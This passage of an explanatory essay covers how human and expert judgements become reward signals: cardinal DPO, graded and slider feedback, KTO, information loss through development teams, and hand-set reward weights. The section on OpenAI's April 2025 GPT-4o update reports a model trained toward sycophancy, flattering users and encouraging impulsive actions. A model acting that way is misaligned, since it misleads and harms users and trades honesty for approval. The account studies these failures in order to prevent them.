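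Collecting a hundred judgements of every pair would make the frequencies more accurate, but it wouldn't solve the deeper problem that they don't measure how much an improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare an answer with an obvious spelling mistake to one with dangerous medical advice. Nearly everybody would choose the corrected version in both cases. If 99 out of 100 people do, the formula gives both improvements a gap of 4.6. The gap measures how reliably people can tell which answer is better, and they can be as sure about a trivial improvement as about an important one.

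In specialist work, the formula can instead understate a serious error. Suppose one answer overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs and only some raters know enough to notice, so 60 out of 100 choose the safe answer. The formula gives a gap of 0.4, about a tenth of the gap for the spelling mistake.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the strengths people report bunch more tightly in the middle and have thinner tails than the logistic curve that Bradley–Terry assumes. This argument is weaker, because the curve describes how people waver over a single pair and does not restrict how much improvements differ from one pair to another.

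### Asking what an improvement is worth

To address this, the project had labellers compare two answers to the same prompt, choose the better one, and enter the most they would happily pay to receive it instead of the other. Economists have long used this measure, called *willingness to pay*, to estimate how much people value something. Its advantage over ratings is that five dollars is worth five times as much as one, while we can't say that an answer rated 5 is five times as good as an answer rated 1. For part of the data, labellers used a reference improvement worth 1 as their unit.

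The resulting dataset contains more than 25,000 pairs of answers from public collections of chatbot conversations. Labellers reported spending about 6 to 10% longer per item when they added a price than when they only chose an answer. One labeller valued getting a proper explanation of data structures instead of a spreadsheet error message at 6.34. A more formal definition of "nuclear family" was valued at 0.13.

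The learning system fits rewards whose differences match these prices. If w is the price of moving from answer A to answer B, and r is the reward for an answer, it minimises the sum of (r(B) − r(A) − w)² over all pairs. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, this procedure finds the preferred model if people's values add up across prompts and an extra dollar is worth the same to them however much they have already spent. They call the version that trains a language model directly *cardinal* DPO.

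On held-out examples, the cardinal method predicted prices with 56% lower squared error than ordinary DPO. Some advantage is unsurprising, since only the cardinal method was trained on prices. But the improvement also suggests that labellers didn't choose the prices arbitrarily, because the method could have learned little from arbitrary numbers.

Three training experiments followed.

- *A choice between two models.* Labellers judged answers to three prompts and also said which of two models they preferred overall. In 401 trials, the cardinal method put more weight on the preferred model 90% of the time and DPO did so 83% of the time. They disagreed in 48 trials. In those the cardinal method was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. (A labeller who had no preference counted as a success for both.)
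- *Simulated labels.* An existing reward model played the part of the human and supplied either the exact gap between two answers or only its direction. Training on the exact gaps gave a 50% higher average reward. The cardinal method was ahead after 2,000 steps of where DPO stood after 14,000.
- *Real labels and a real chatbot.* After training a small language model on the collected prices, the researchers counted how often each method gave the preferred answer the higher reward. Cardinal DPO did so for 51.6% of held-out pairs and DPO for 51.1%, which is practically a coin toss in both cases. When each pair counted in proportion to its price, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Cardinal DPO did somewhat better where the difference was one of substance and clearly worse where it was one of style, with 55.6% against 66.7%.

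The first experiment is the most direct test of the theorem. It also shows that comparisons are often enough, since plain DPO chose well in five out of six trials. However, the researchers had piloted several designs and expanded this one because its early results looked promising. In the second experiment, the simulated labeller never misjudged a gap, so the improvement is closer to an upper limit than to what people would achieve. The third is the most realistic and has the smallest effects. Its results also depend on a setting that controls how far training may move the model from its starting point. At one value the cardinal method led 65% to 50%, and at another both scored 34%.

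The five labellers were undergraduates and freelancers with experience of labelling chatbot answers. None was a domain expert, and they earned about $15 an hour. They never paid the sums they named. Whitfill and Slocum cite research finding that hypothetical and real payments do not differ greatly, but that research did not involve physicians pricing a safer answer for someone else's child. The labellers agreed with one another about 67% of the time on a small shared set of items.

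The method would also be harder to apply to specialists who judge different kinds of cases. To put labellers on a common scale, the researchers suggest dividing each person's prices by the standard deviation of those prices, a measure of how widely they spread. This is harmless if everyone judges the same mix of cases. But if one physician sees only emergencies and another sees only questions about vitamins, the division gives both sets of prices the same spread, which removes the difference in importance that the prices were supposed to record.

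### Sliders and graded choices

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues had tried something similar in robotics four years earlier, in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021). They replaced the choice between two robot movements with a slider, whose ends meant a strong preference for one movement or the other and whose middle meant no preference. The robot had to learn the weights in its reward, which was a weighted sum of features such as the speed of its arm and the drink it served. From a choice, such a system can learn only which side of a line the weights fall on, but an exact slider position places them on a particular line, which rules out far more possibilities.

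In simulations of a driving task, the match between learned and true weights after 20 questions was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with choices, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers then asked two groups, of 18 and 14 people, to train a robot to bring a drink. After ten questions each, the rewards learned from sliders predicted people's later answers better than those learned from choices. But participants found choosing easier, did not consider the slider more expressive, and rated the resulting robot behaviour about the same either way.

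Noise may explain part of this. In the simulations, slider positions were typically off by 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, but for real people the researchers had to assume 0.35. If true preferences are spread evenly along the slider, errors of 0.35 reduce the information in each answer from a possible 4.4 bits, for 21 positions, to less than 1. A plain choice with the same errors carries about half a bit, so the slider's advantage is far smaller than its number of positions suggests.

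Grades can record more than a choice between two answers, but less than a slider. Several public datasets record whether one answer is "slightly better", "better" or "significantly better" than another, and engineers have had to decide how large a difference in reward each grade represents. Meta's Llama 2 team tried adding 3, 2, 1 or 0 to the required reward gap, depending on the grade. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the boundaries between grades, adjusting them together with the rewards to make the observed grades as likely as possible. If the learned boundaries are 0.5 and 2, a gap of 1 counts as "slightly better" and a gap of 3 as something stronger.

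With the same data and base model, this method made 282 errors on a standard test of reward models, 35% fewer than the 433 made by plain Bradley–Terry. The average size of the errors fell by 87%, although some of that may only be because the two models express rewards on different scales. The researchers also fitted boundaries to finished reward models that had used hand-picked values for the grades. The best of these predicted the exact grade 16% of the time, against 30% for the new method. Information about strength has to enter during training because engineers can't fully restore it later.

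The new method's main version had the highest overall score in seven of twelve combinations of dataset, base model and test when compared with the hand-picked values. So most of the benefit seems to come from using the grades at all. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem applies to grades too, since everything above the top boundary counts as "significantly better", whether the rejected answer was garbled or would have killed the patient.

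### The case for two buttons

A number is not necessarily as good as a choice, even though anyone can turn scores into choices by sorting them. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) compared the two in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks with 100 crowd workers each. A random half of the workers gave numbers, such as the distance between two cities or the age of a person in a photograph. The others saw the items in pairs and chose the one with the larger value. The researchers then sorted the numbers to turn them into choices too.

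| Task | Error when choosing | Error when scoring | Median time choosing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Choosing was faster and more accurate in all five of these tasks. It also produced fewer disagreements in the other two, rating advertising slogans and search results, which had no correct answers. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare things by scoring each one mentally and checking which score is higher, because sorting their scores would then have worked just as well. Fewer errors can make each answer much more informative. If the mistakes fall at random, a comparison of two distances with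 a 17% error rate carries 0.34 bits about which is longer, while one with a 46% error rate carries less than 0.01.

The researchers then worked out what happens when many noisy judgements are combined. Suppose people make n judgements, spread evenly over d items, and the typical error of a single score is σ. The best possible estimate from scores has an average squared error of

d × σ² / n

For comparisons, the error also shrinks in proportion to d / n, multiplied by a factor that depends on how noisy the comparisons are. Doubling the number of labels halves the error in both cases. The limit of one bit per label therefore makes comparisons worse by a constant factor, which lower noise can cancel. The known bounds on that factor are too wide to show exactly how low the noise must be for comparisons to do better. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers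 before choosing one.

Choices have a further advantage when several people contribute. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a follow-up to this work, notes that some evaluators give inflated scores and others conservative ones, and that the same person's scoring may change over time. A harsh grader and a generous one will still make the same choice between two answers if they rank them the same way. Experts can differ in how they use even a three-point scale. In *MATRI* (2026), experts in maternal health rated an assistant's answers from 1 to 3, and their agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.45 for correctness and 0.14 for communication quality.

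The range a designer chooses for a rating form affects the result. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that human and model graders agreed best on a 0-to-5 scale. According to *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), the scale's design also affects how well models' scores match human labels.

Choices are not always more consistent than ratings, though. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had 16 university students rate machine translations on a five-point scale while 14 others chose between two translations. Agreement within each group was nearly the same, at 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for choices, where 1 is perfect. Agreement on the ratings rose to 0.28 when the researchers corrected for each student's tendency to rate high or low, a correction that has no equivalent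 for choices. Reward models trained on the corrected ratings also matched an independent measure of translation quality more closely than those trained on choices.

Judging translation quality differs from judging the distance between cities because two imperfect translations often have different faults, and a student choosing between them has to weigh those faults against each other. Students who chose between translations said the hardest part was telling apart similar or similarly bad ones. Those who rated translations said it was weighing different types of error and judging long sentences with few but essential mistakes. Both groups would find the fever answer hard to judge, since almost everything in it is fine.

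*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) models a rater with strong opinions who reports the square of the true reward, so 0.1 is rated 0.01 and 0.3 is rated 0.09. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.08, so random errors hide it more easily. Learning from comparisons has better mathematical guarantees when ratings have this kind of bias and comparisons don't, but it has no provable advantage when both are equally biased. The success of comparisons in practice would then depend on people being less biased when they compare than when they rate.

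### Making more of weak labels

Binary labels are also plentiful, because chatbot users will click a thumb up or down without being paid and need to see only one answer to do it. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method designed for this kind of label. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation, after the psychologists who described how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point.

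The reward for each labelled answer is the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability of giving that answer and the original model's. Training subtracts a reference point from this reward, an estimate of how far the new model has drifted from the original overall, and passes the result through an S-shaped curve. It then pushes "good" answers up the curve and "bad" ones down. The reference point rises as the model drifts, so changing the model a great deal gains nothing by itself.

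The researchers split the pairs in existing comparisons and labelled each winner "good" and each loser "bad". KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). One model answered 53.5% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly after training with KTO, against 40.0% with DPO. When KTO used only one answer from each pair, which halved the data, the model still scored 50.0%. In another test, the researchers discarded 90% of the "good" examples, and KTO still did better than DPO did with all of them. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) has since applied the approach to language models that do not write from left to right.

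The researchers derived the labels in the main experiments from the comparisons, so the labels contained no extra information. KTO's success must therefore come from how it uses them. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that it handles noise better. The S-shaped curve is nearly flat at both ends, so an answer to which the model already assigns an extremely high or low probability has little effect on training. This mostly prevents a terrible answer labelled "good" by mistake from changing the model. When raters disagree, KTO by default trains the model towards the majority's preferred answer, whereas DPO can in the worst case produce a model that gives the minority's preferred answer more often.

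This is a sensible way to treat feedback from many casual users, but it carries a risk with specialists. The researchers acknowledge that KTO may also ignore examples that are hard to learn but necessary. A lone paediatrician's rejection of the calm fever answer could be one of them. The researchers recommend KTO when feedback is already binary, when good and bad examples are very unequal in number, or when comparisons are noisy and contradictory. If the comparisons are clean and consistent, they expect DPO to do better.

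### Which label for which task

Much of the conflict between these results comes from different assumptions about whether the system has to make trade-offs. Ji and colleagues analyse a policy that can choose the best action for each situation separately. Knowing the order of the actions is then enough, because improving one answer never makes another worse. Whitfill and Slocum assume a limited range of possible models, where a gain on one prompt may mean a loss on another. A chatbot with one set of parameters for medicine, law and small talk is closer to the second case, as is any single answer that has to balance completeness against length. An engineer who only wants to pick the best of ten candidate answers to one question does not need to know how much better one answer is than another.

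How much time a binary label saves also depends on the task. Crowd workers took more than three times as long to count spelling mistakes as to say which paragraph had more. But a physician who has spent ten minutes checking an answer against a patient's history has done most of the work before she fills in the form, and adding a number takes her only seconds. The 6 to 10% that Whitfill and Slocum's labellers reported is probably closer to her situation. The abundance of binary labels also matters less in her case, because there are few paediatricians and each can read only so many answers, and discarding most of what an expert has concluded loses more when experts are scarcer.

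The test that Shah and colleagues propose would help to settle how finely a physician can grade. If physicians give very different figures when they assess the same cases twice, the extra digits are noise, and three or four grades may capture everything they can reliably express.

An engineer can also keep the yes-or-no buttons and ask more questions. Twenty yes-or-no questions about one answer can carry up to 20 bits, more than a slider. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared two automated ways of grading health advice against a panel of six clinical experts. A system that broke the judgement into many narrow yes-or-no checks reached a kappa of 0.79 with the experts, while one that gave holistic scores reached 0.43. The systems also used different criteria, so the result does not isolate the effect of yes-or-no answers, but it does show that such answers need not be crude if each question is narrow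 enough.

In the fever case, a physician can record her reason in a second by clicking "no" beside "asks for the child's age." The engineer still has to decide how much that "no" should count, unless the physician specifies it.

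## How expert knowledge passes through a development team

When a physician marks "no" beside the criterion "asks for the child's age", that judgment usually passes through other people before it is used in training. These may include a vendor, a project manager and an engineer.

### What a relay can pass on

Call the physician's judgement X, the record that reaches the project manager Y, and the manager's summary Z. The *mutual information* between judgement and record, written I(X; Y), is the number of bits one learns about X on average by seeing Y. If the manager knows nothing about the physician's judgement beyond what is in the record, then

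I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

This is the *data processing inequality*. It follows from two ways of calculating how much the record and the summary together reveal about the judgement. The total is I(X; Y), because a summary made from the record alone adds nothing to what the record reveals. The total is also I(X; Z) plus whatever the record adds to the summary, which cannot be less than zero. I(X; Z) therefore cannot be larger than I(X; Y).

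Suppose the physician approves half the answers she sees, so that each verdict carries 1 bit. An assistant copies her verdicts into a spreadsheet and gets one in ten wrong at random. Each entry then carries 1 − H(0.1) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about her verdict, where H is the binary entropy function. A second assistant copies the spreadsheet with the same error rate. An entry in the new copy is wrong if exactly one of the two assistants made an error, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, so it carries 1 − H(0.18) = 0.32 bits. An entry in a third copy, made with the same error rate, would carry 0.20 bits.

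No method can recover the lost information from the last copy alone. More verdicts can make up for random errors, but at 0.32 bits each, it takes at least three times as many to convey as much as perfect copies would. Collecting more verdicts does not restore what a relay always leaves out, such as the physician's comments when the project manager deletes the comment field.

Much depends on the relay knowing only what the record contains. Suppose the second assistant sits in on the physician's session instead of copying the spreadsheet, and takes separate notes that are wrong in 10% of entries, independently of the first assistant's mistakes. Together, the two sets of notes carry 0.74 bits per verdict, more than twice as much as the copy of a copy. Similarly, an engineer who has watched physicians at work may read "answer incomplete" in a report and correctly guess that the physician was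 thinking of the child's age.

The inequality also covers only information about the expert's judgement, so it doesn't limit what an engineer adds about the task or the model. The information that survives is not always usable. A video of the physician thinking aloud would hold more information than any spreadsheet, but most training procedures could not use it.

### What engineers add

Engineers often know things that experts don't, such as which data exist, what a model can learn from them, and what can be measured. *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (2025), which draws lessons from a Canadian cancer registry, warns that ignoring either clinical or machine-learning expertise can produce a flawed system and even harm patients. Park, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists*, give two reasons for keeping data scientists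 between the experts and the model. People without machine-learning training who adjust a model directly may fit it too closely to the cases in front of them. Data scientists who understand what the expert knows can also apply that knowledge to different algorithms and reuse it for later tasks.

Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran (2024), in *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, describe a case where this worked. Using four years of fieldwork at a large fashion company they call Weave, they compared two projects by the same AI developers. The first concerned ten *allocators*, who decide how much stock each of about 180 shops receives. Their software forecast each shop's sales and recommended quantities, but the allocators often overrode it. When a developer asked one allocator how he decided when to override it, he said it was hard to explain: "It's a feeling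 you get after doing this for a while."

The developers did not need to turn this feeling into rules. All the allocators complained about the forecasts, which came from a simple weighted moving average of past sales. The developers replaced it with a neural network without changing the allocators' screen. Allocation decisions improved in a trial in the summer of 2021, and by early 2022 every allocator had the new forecasts. The developers had the skill to improve the forecasts from the start, but they learned only from the allocators that the forecasts were what needed improving.

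### A teaching chatbot followed for twelve weeks

The team in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) also wanted its experts' help, but relied on them less and less as the work went on. The team, at a private American university, was building InstructAI, a chatbot that advises university teachers on their teaching. Annalisa Szymanski, who had led the study of dietitians and mathematics teachers, joined the team between June and August 2025. She observed the work for 70.8 hours over 12 weeks, followed the team's messages and documents, and interviewed developers and experts.

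The team consisted of a project manager, a technical lead and a software engineer, all with experience of AI. A scholar from the university's teaching centre set the goals. Most of the expertise came from the centre's consultants, who meet teachers privately to discuss problems with their classes.

The developers wanted examples of good consultations to train the model and to judge its answers. They first hoped to record real ones, but dropped the idea because recording would have required consent and extra work, and might have made teachers less open or kept them away. They then staged consultations with four people who had taught. The transcripts were full of hesitations and short filler replies, needed a lot of editing, and did not resemble the way people type to a chatbot.

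Finally, the developers built a simulator, a chatbot that played a teacher with a problem. They paid 18 experts by the hour to advise it in writing, on their own schedules, and collected over 130 dialogues. The simulator brought in far more experts than the staged sessions had, but it changed what they could contribute. One consultant explained that teachers sometimes come "in a place of vulnerability", with their careers at risk, and a simulated teacher does not face that risk. Szymanski and colleagues also report that the short written answers did not fully express the experts' reasoning.

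The software engineer considered typed dialogues more practical because nobody had to remove short answers and fillers. Their absence may also have been a loss, since a consultant can use a short reply to let a worried teacher keep talking.

Before relying on the simulator, the team had an LLM judge grade its questions against a team member's criteria, which included the breadth of the teachers' concerns. The scores ranged from good to excellent, but an expert who used the simulator complained that it repeated the same problems. This expert could manage only two or three conversations at a time and looked for the more interesting ones to stay engaged, so the dialogues may contain fewer of the dull, common problems that teachers bring to the centre.

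The team decided that 130 dialogues were too few and too similar for training, so it generated synthetic ones modelled on them and ended up with 1,000. These may well contain more about teaching than the originals, because a language model adds general knowledge, but the data processing inequality means they cannot contain more about how these 18 experts advise people. Any tendency in the generator, such as offering a list of tips before asking what had happened in class, could also have been repeated hundreds of times.

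Nobody had time to check the synthetic dialogues directly, so the developers assessed only what the model wrote after training on them. A bad answer might have come from the experts' dialogues, the synthetic ones or the training itself. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models, and named it the *Results-Actionability Gap*. Teams collect evaluations but cannot tell whether a failure came from the instructions to the model, the documents it retrieved or the model itself, so they may receive an expert's verdict intact and still change nothing.

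To grade the chatbot, the developers first drafted criteria from online advice about good teaching consultations, but they found the result generic. The project manager guessed that the developers' own criteria would score six out of ten and that experts could raise them to perhaps nine. The team therefore held three 90-minute workshops with two experts each, for a total of nine hours of expert time.

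In each workshop, the experts heard how an LLM judge would use the criteria, then edited the developers' draft. They compared the judge's scores with their own opinions of some answers, and at the end they tried the chatbot. When they disagreed with the judge, they clarified wording, refined the scales and added context. But they could not rerun the judge to see whether an edit had changed its scores, so they made only minor changes and left the structure of the draft alone. One expert asked for a way to change the wording and see how the score changed.

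The experts also spent some of the nine hours working out what the task was. One found it hard to remember that the judge was evaluating the chatbot while the experts were evaluating the criteria. Another needed more time to relate the criteria to their work experience and would have liked to see them beforehand. The experts may have had better criteria in mind than those they left in the document. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, a coding agent wrote out its interpretation of each clinician's request so that the clinician could correct it before development began.

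**Applying the criteria.** The team asked experts to grade the chatbot's answers, which meant reading whole conversations, deciding which criteria applied, and giving a score and a reason for each. This proved too tedious, so the developers took over, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how the experts would apply the criteria. That may be true, and it is the exception to the data processing inequality, because people who have listened to an expert for hours know more than the written criteria contain. But the developers would be least likely to notice what they had not understood.

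The developers also adjusted their instructions to the LLM judge until its rankings better matched the manual grades, which by now came from both experts and developers. The more of these grades the developers supplied, the more the team was fitting the judge to the developers' idea of what the experts thought. The technical lead noticed that a small addition to the instructions could change the judge's scores. A later section covers how reliable such judges are.

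**Dropping criteria.** The team used the scores to compare its chatbot with another model. If most scores on a criterion were perfect, the technical lead said, "maybe that criterion is not important", and the team tried another. This makes sense for choosing between two models, because a criterion that both nearly always meet, such as asking for a child's age, hardly helps to tell them apart.

As part of an objective, however, the same criterion may be the most important one, and the models may pass only because someone trained them to. If the developers remove it, later training no longer rewards the behaviour and may undo it. A perfect score can also mean that the judge cannot detect failures. This mattered for InstructAI because the developers used patterns in the scores to guide further training and changes to the chatbot's instructions. Choosing criteria after seeing the scores may also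 accidentally favour one model. An expert could have said which criteria were essential regardless of the scores, but by this stage the developers were deciding among themselves.

Each of these decisions had a sensible reason, and several helped. The simulator spared real clients, and the developers recognised that their own criteria were too generic. Without the workshops, the criteria would have contained no local expertise. The largest losses probably came where the team saved experts' time and no expert saw the result, as with the synthetic dialogues and the dropped criteria.

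The evidence supports only "probably", because Szymanski and colleagues describe the team's process but did not measure whether it made the chatbot worse, or by how much. Nobody trained a second chatbot on the experts' dialogues alone or had the experts grade the final version blind. The study covers one team of three at one university over one summer, and it ended before the chatbot's release. Szymanski was both a member of the team and the lead analyst, and had previously worked on involving experts in evaluation. Being on the team gave her access to informal reasoning that interviews would have missed, but another observer might have noticed different things. A company with more money, or with experts on its permanent staff, might not have had to make the same compromises.

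### Experts as colleagues and as data collectors

Earlier interview studies suggest that development teams often get little time with domain experts. Park and colleagues interviewed four data scientists at an international technology company, who worked in fields such as law and disaster recovery. One of them got about an hour a week with the experts. To use the time well, the data scientists prepared examples that the model had misclassified, or watched experts label documents line by line.

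Time with an expert was not always enough. In a legal project, the experts' explanations required so much background knowledge that the data scientist couldn't connect them to the model's design. The data scientist then asked the experts to change a text as little as possible until the model changed its label, and to discuss why. This showed which parts of the text ought to matter without requiring the data scientist to learn the law. Another participant heard a lecture on the field's basic concepts and could then decide some categories alone. This saved the experts time, but it meant that a non-expert chose some of the later labels.

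*How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team* (Piorkowski, Park and colleagues, 2021) studied a group at IBM that built AI systems for other departments. It found that the developers, who had to explain data science to people without training in it, held informal lessons and regular meetings to build trust. The study used ten sessions with four people, all on the developers' side.

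Their review of earlier work describes problems on both sides. In biomedical projects, scientists kept asking new questions before the data scientists had answered the previous ones. Elsewhere, data scientists did not know how to turn an expert's problem into one they could solve with data, and some projects needed a third person as a broker. A broker adds another relay, which by the inequality can only lose information unless the broker knows both fields. That knowledge is the reason for having a broker, since an engineer who cannot follow the expert's own explanation learns little from hearing it directly.

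These studies mostly treat the problem as one of language and time, but Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022), in *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, found a problem of status. They interviewed 68 AI developers who built systems for places with few resources, where the experts included farmers and radiologists. The developers treated these experts as data collectors and gave them standardised, repetitive tasks. When the data were poor, developers blamed the experts, whom they saw as lazy, corrupt or unwilling to follow instructions, and tried to discipline them.

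An engineer who expects experts to be lazy will read an unusual label as a mistake. Suppose a radiologist keeps leaving a field blank because the scan doesn't show the answer. If the developer requires an entry in every field, the dataset will look more complete but contain less of what the radiologist knows. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan interviewed only the developers, so their study shows how developers saw the experts, and some of the complaints about careless work may have been justified.

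Loss of this kind can stay hidden until a system is in use. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), 92% of 53 practitioners in India, the United States and Africa described at least one *data cascade*, an early data problem that causes growing trouble later. In one example, developers trained eye disease detection models on clean images, and the models failed in use when small specks of dust appeared. Anyone who took such images every day could probably have predicted the dust, but would have had no reason to mention it while labelling clean ones.

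Practice seems to have changed since then, at least in some companies. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in 2025, and 15 described experts as continuing collaborators who helped define criteria and returned to check whether a product was improving. Six questioned the value of simple user ratings. One who worked on legal research said a thumbs-down could not show which of several failures had occurred. The interviewees were volunteers recruited through professional networks, conferences and social media, so they may take evaluation more seriously than most practitioners.

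One of them also described how developers misjudge what they see. His team watched people think aloud while using a voice system. When the system did something only roughly related to the request, the technical staff called it a bug, while the user was delighted and said it had done just what they wanted. If only the developers had graded the session, they would have recorded a failure. The user's delight does not prove that the system was right, but a single grade from either side would have hidden a disagreement worth knowing about.

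### When experts want different things

The second project at Weave went wrong for a different reason. The company asked the same developers to improve "retail productivity", the relation between a shop's payroll and its sales. The developers spoke to three groups who knew about staff scheduling, and each had its own idea of a good schedule.

- *Finance managers* wanted to keep payroll below a set percentage of sales.
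- *District managers* wanted staff numbers to match the number of customers, so that nobody stood idle.
- *Shop managers* wanted to give their most experienced staff a full 40 hours, because cutting those hours would damage morale.

The developers could understand all of this and still not know what to optimise. Of about 180 shop managers, they had selected nine and reached only five, and schedules varied with the size of the shop and the manager's experience. The records were also misleading. Finance had given the shops a spreadsheet that calculated the maximum hours they could schedule. One manager admitted entering numbers until it showed the target of 5%. Another had scheduled 2,116 hours in a week for which the spreadsheet allowed 1,814. A model trained on the spreadsheets would have learned how managers satisfied the finance department rather than how they ran their shops.

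After nearly a year, under pressure to deliver something, the developers chose the finance department's objective. Narayanan and colleagues call the choice arbitrary. The finance team had been the most involved, and satisfying that team looked like the easiest way to finish. The developers doubted the objective because they had seen shop managers ignore payroll recommendations. They built a tool that classified shops by past payroll performance to help the finance department set targets. The tool had no effect on revenue or costs in a trial with 20 shops, and the company abandoned it in November 2023.

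The three groups disagreed about what a schedule was for, so better communication with any one of them would not have helped. Someone with authority over all three needed to decide, but the decision fell to developers who had no such authority. The first project avoided this problem because all ten allocators did similar work, reported to one manager and agreed about what was wrong. Two projects are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered. Scheduling may also be harder to improve than sales forecasts.

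The allocators in the first project had followed the developers' progress eagerly and made suggestions, but by December 2023 the company employed about half as many of them because the better forecasts needed less correction. The InstructAI experts also had worries about their jobs. One joked about giving "all my tips and tricks" to a system that was trying to take the expert's job, though the experts trusted their university and most doubted that a chatbot could replace them. They would have been less comfortable helping a commercial company. Narayanan and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts withheld or obscured what they knew for fear of losing power or their jobs. If that happens, the knowledge never reaches the first relay, and the engineer is unlikely to notice.

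### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The people in charge can also hear expert judgement and overrule it because of a metric. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version was *sycophantic*: it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thought had gone wrong.

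OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

That can happen even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.58. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, and training favors flattery. The next section covers how engineers choose such weights.

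OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but each rating recorded only how a user felt about one answer when they read it. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who enjoys hearing that a bad business plan is brilliant will click thumbs-up, and the dataset will not include what later happens to the business.

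Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Internal experts also talked to the model, as they do before every launch, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, although the company had discussed that risk before, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had no score to compare with their impression.

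OpenAI then had to choose between the positive measurements and its testers' "subjective flags", and it launched the model. It later called this "the wrong call" and wrote that the testers had noticed something its other measures missed. The testers' unease reached the people who decided, but they gave it too little weight.

OpenAI describes these testers as experienced model designers who know its written principles for model behaviour, so they were closer to AI engineers than to domain experts such as physicians or chemists. Only the users could say whether they liked an answer. The case is therefore better evidence of how organisations weigh hard-to-measure judgements than of the gap between specialists and engineers. A therapist reviewing the same conversations might have been able to say what was wrong, but there is no way to know whether that would have stopped the launch.

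OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. Whether this is a good rule depends on how often testers' unease is justified, and the company's account covers only one case, chosen because it ended badly. If testers find something slightly off in most updates, and most of those updates are harmless, heeding every warning would block most releases for little benefit. A record of every warning and its outcome, including launches that went well, would show how much weight to give testers' unease.

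## How engineers turn an expert's preferences into reward weights

In the invented GPT-4o example, giving more weight to thumbs ratings was enough to make flattery score higher than honesty. Someone has to choose such weights whenever a reward combines several measurements. Most research on how engineers choose them has been in robotics, driving and simple games, where they can train a policy in a simulator and count its successes.

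### Features, weights and totals

An engineer who writes a reward function by hand usually works in a loop.

1. *Choose features.* A feature is something a computer can measure while the system acts, such as a car's speed or the damage from a collision.
2. *Give each feature a weight.* The reward is the sum w1 × f1 + w2 × f2 + …, where each f is a feature and each w is its weight. A positive weight rewards a feature and a negative weight penalises it.
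3. *Train a policy.* Training searches for behaviour that earns the highest total reward over a whole drive or game. This total is called the *return*.
4. *Watch what the policy does.*
5. *Adjust the weights or the features, and train again.*

Scoring functions for molecules, the subject of the next section, often come about in a similar way.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars. One of those papers, which introduced the driving simulator CARLA, used a reward function that added up changes in five features.

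| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Progress towards the destination, in metres | 1 |
| Speed, in km/h | 0.05 |
| Collision damage, from 0 to 1 | −0.00002 |
| Share of the car on the pavement | −2 |
| Share of the car in the opposite lane | −2 |

Suppose a trip is one kilometre long and the car reaches 60 km/h. A successful trip earns 1,000 for distance and 3 for speed, or 1,003. If the car drives well for 500 metres, then swerves into the opposite lane and crashes, it earns 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501. A car that stays parked earns 0. These weights therefore rank a certain crash far above staying parked, though almost anyone would prefer to leave the car parked.

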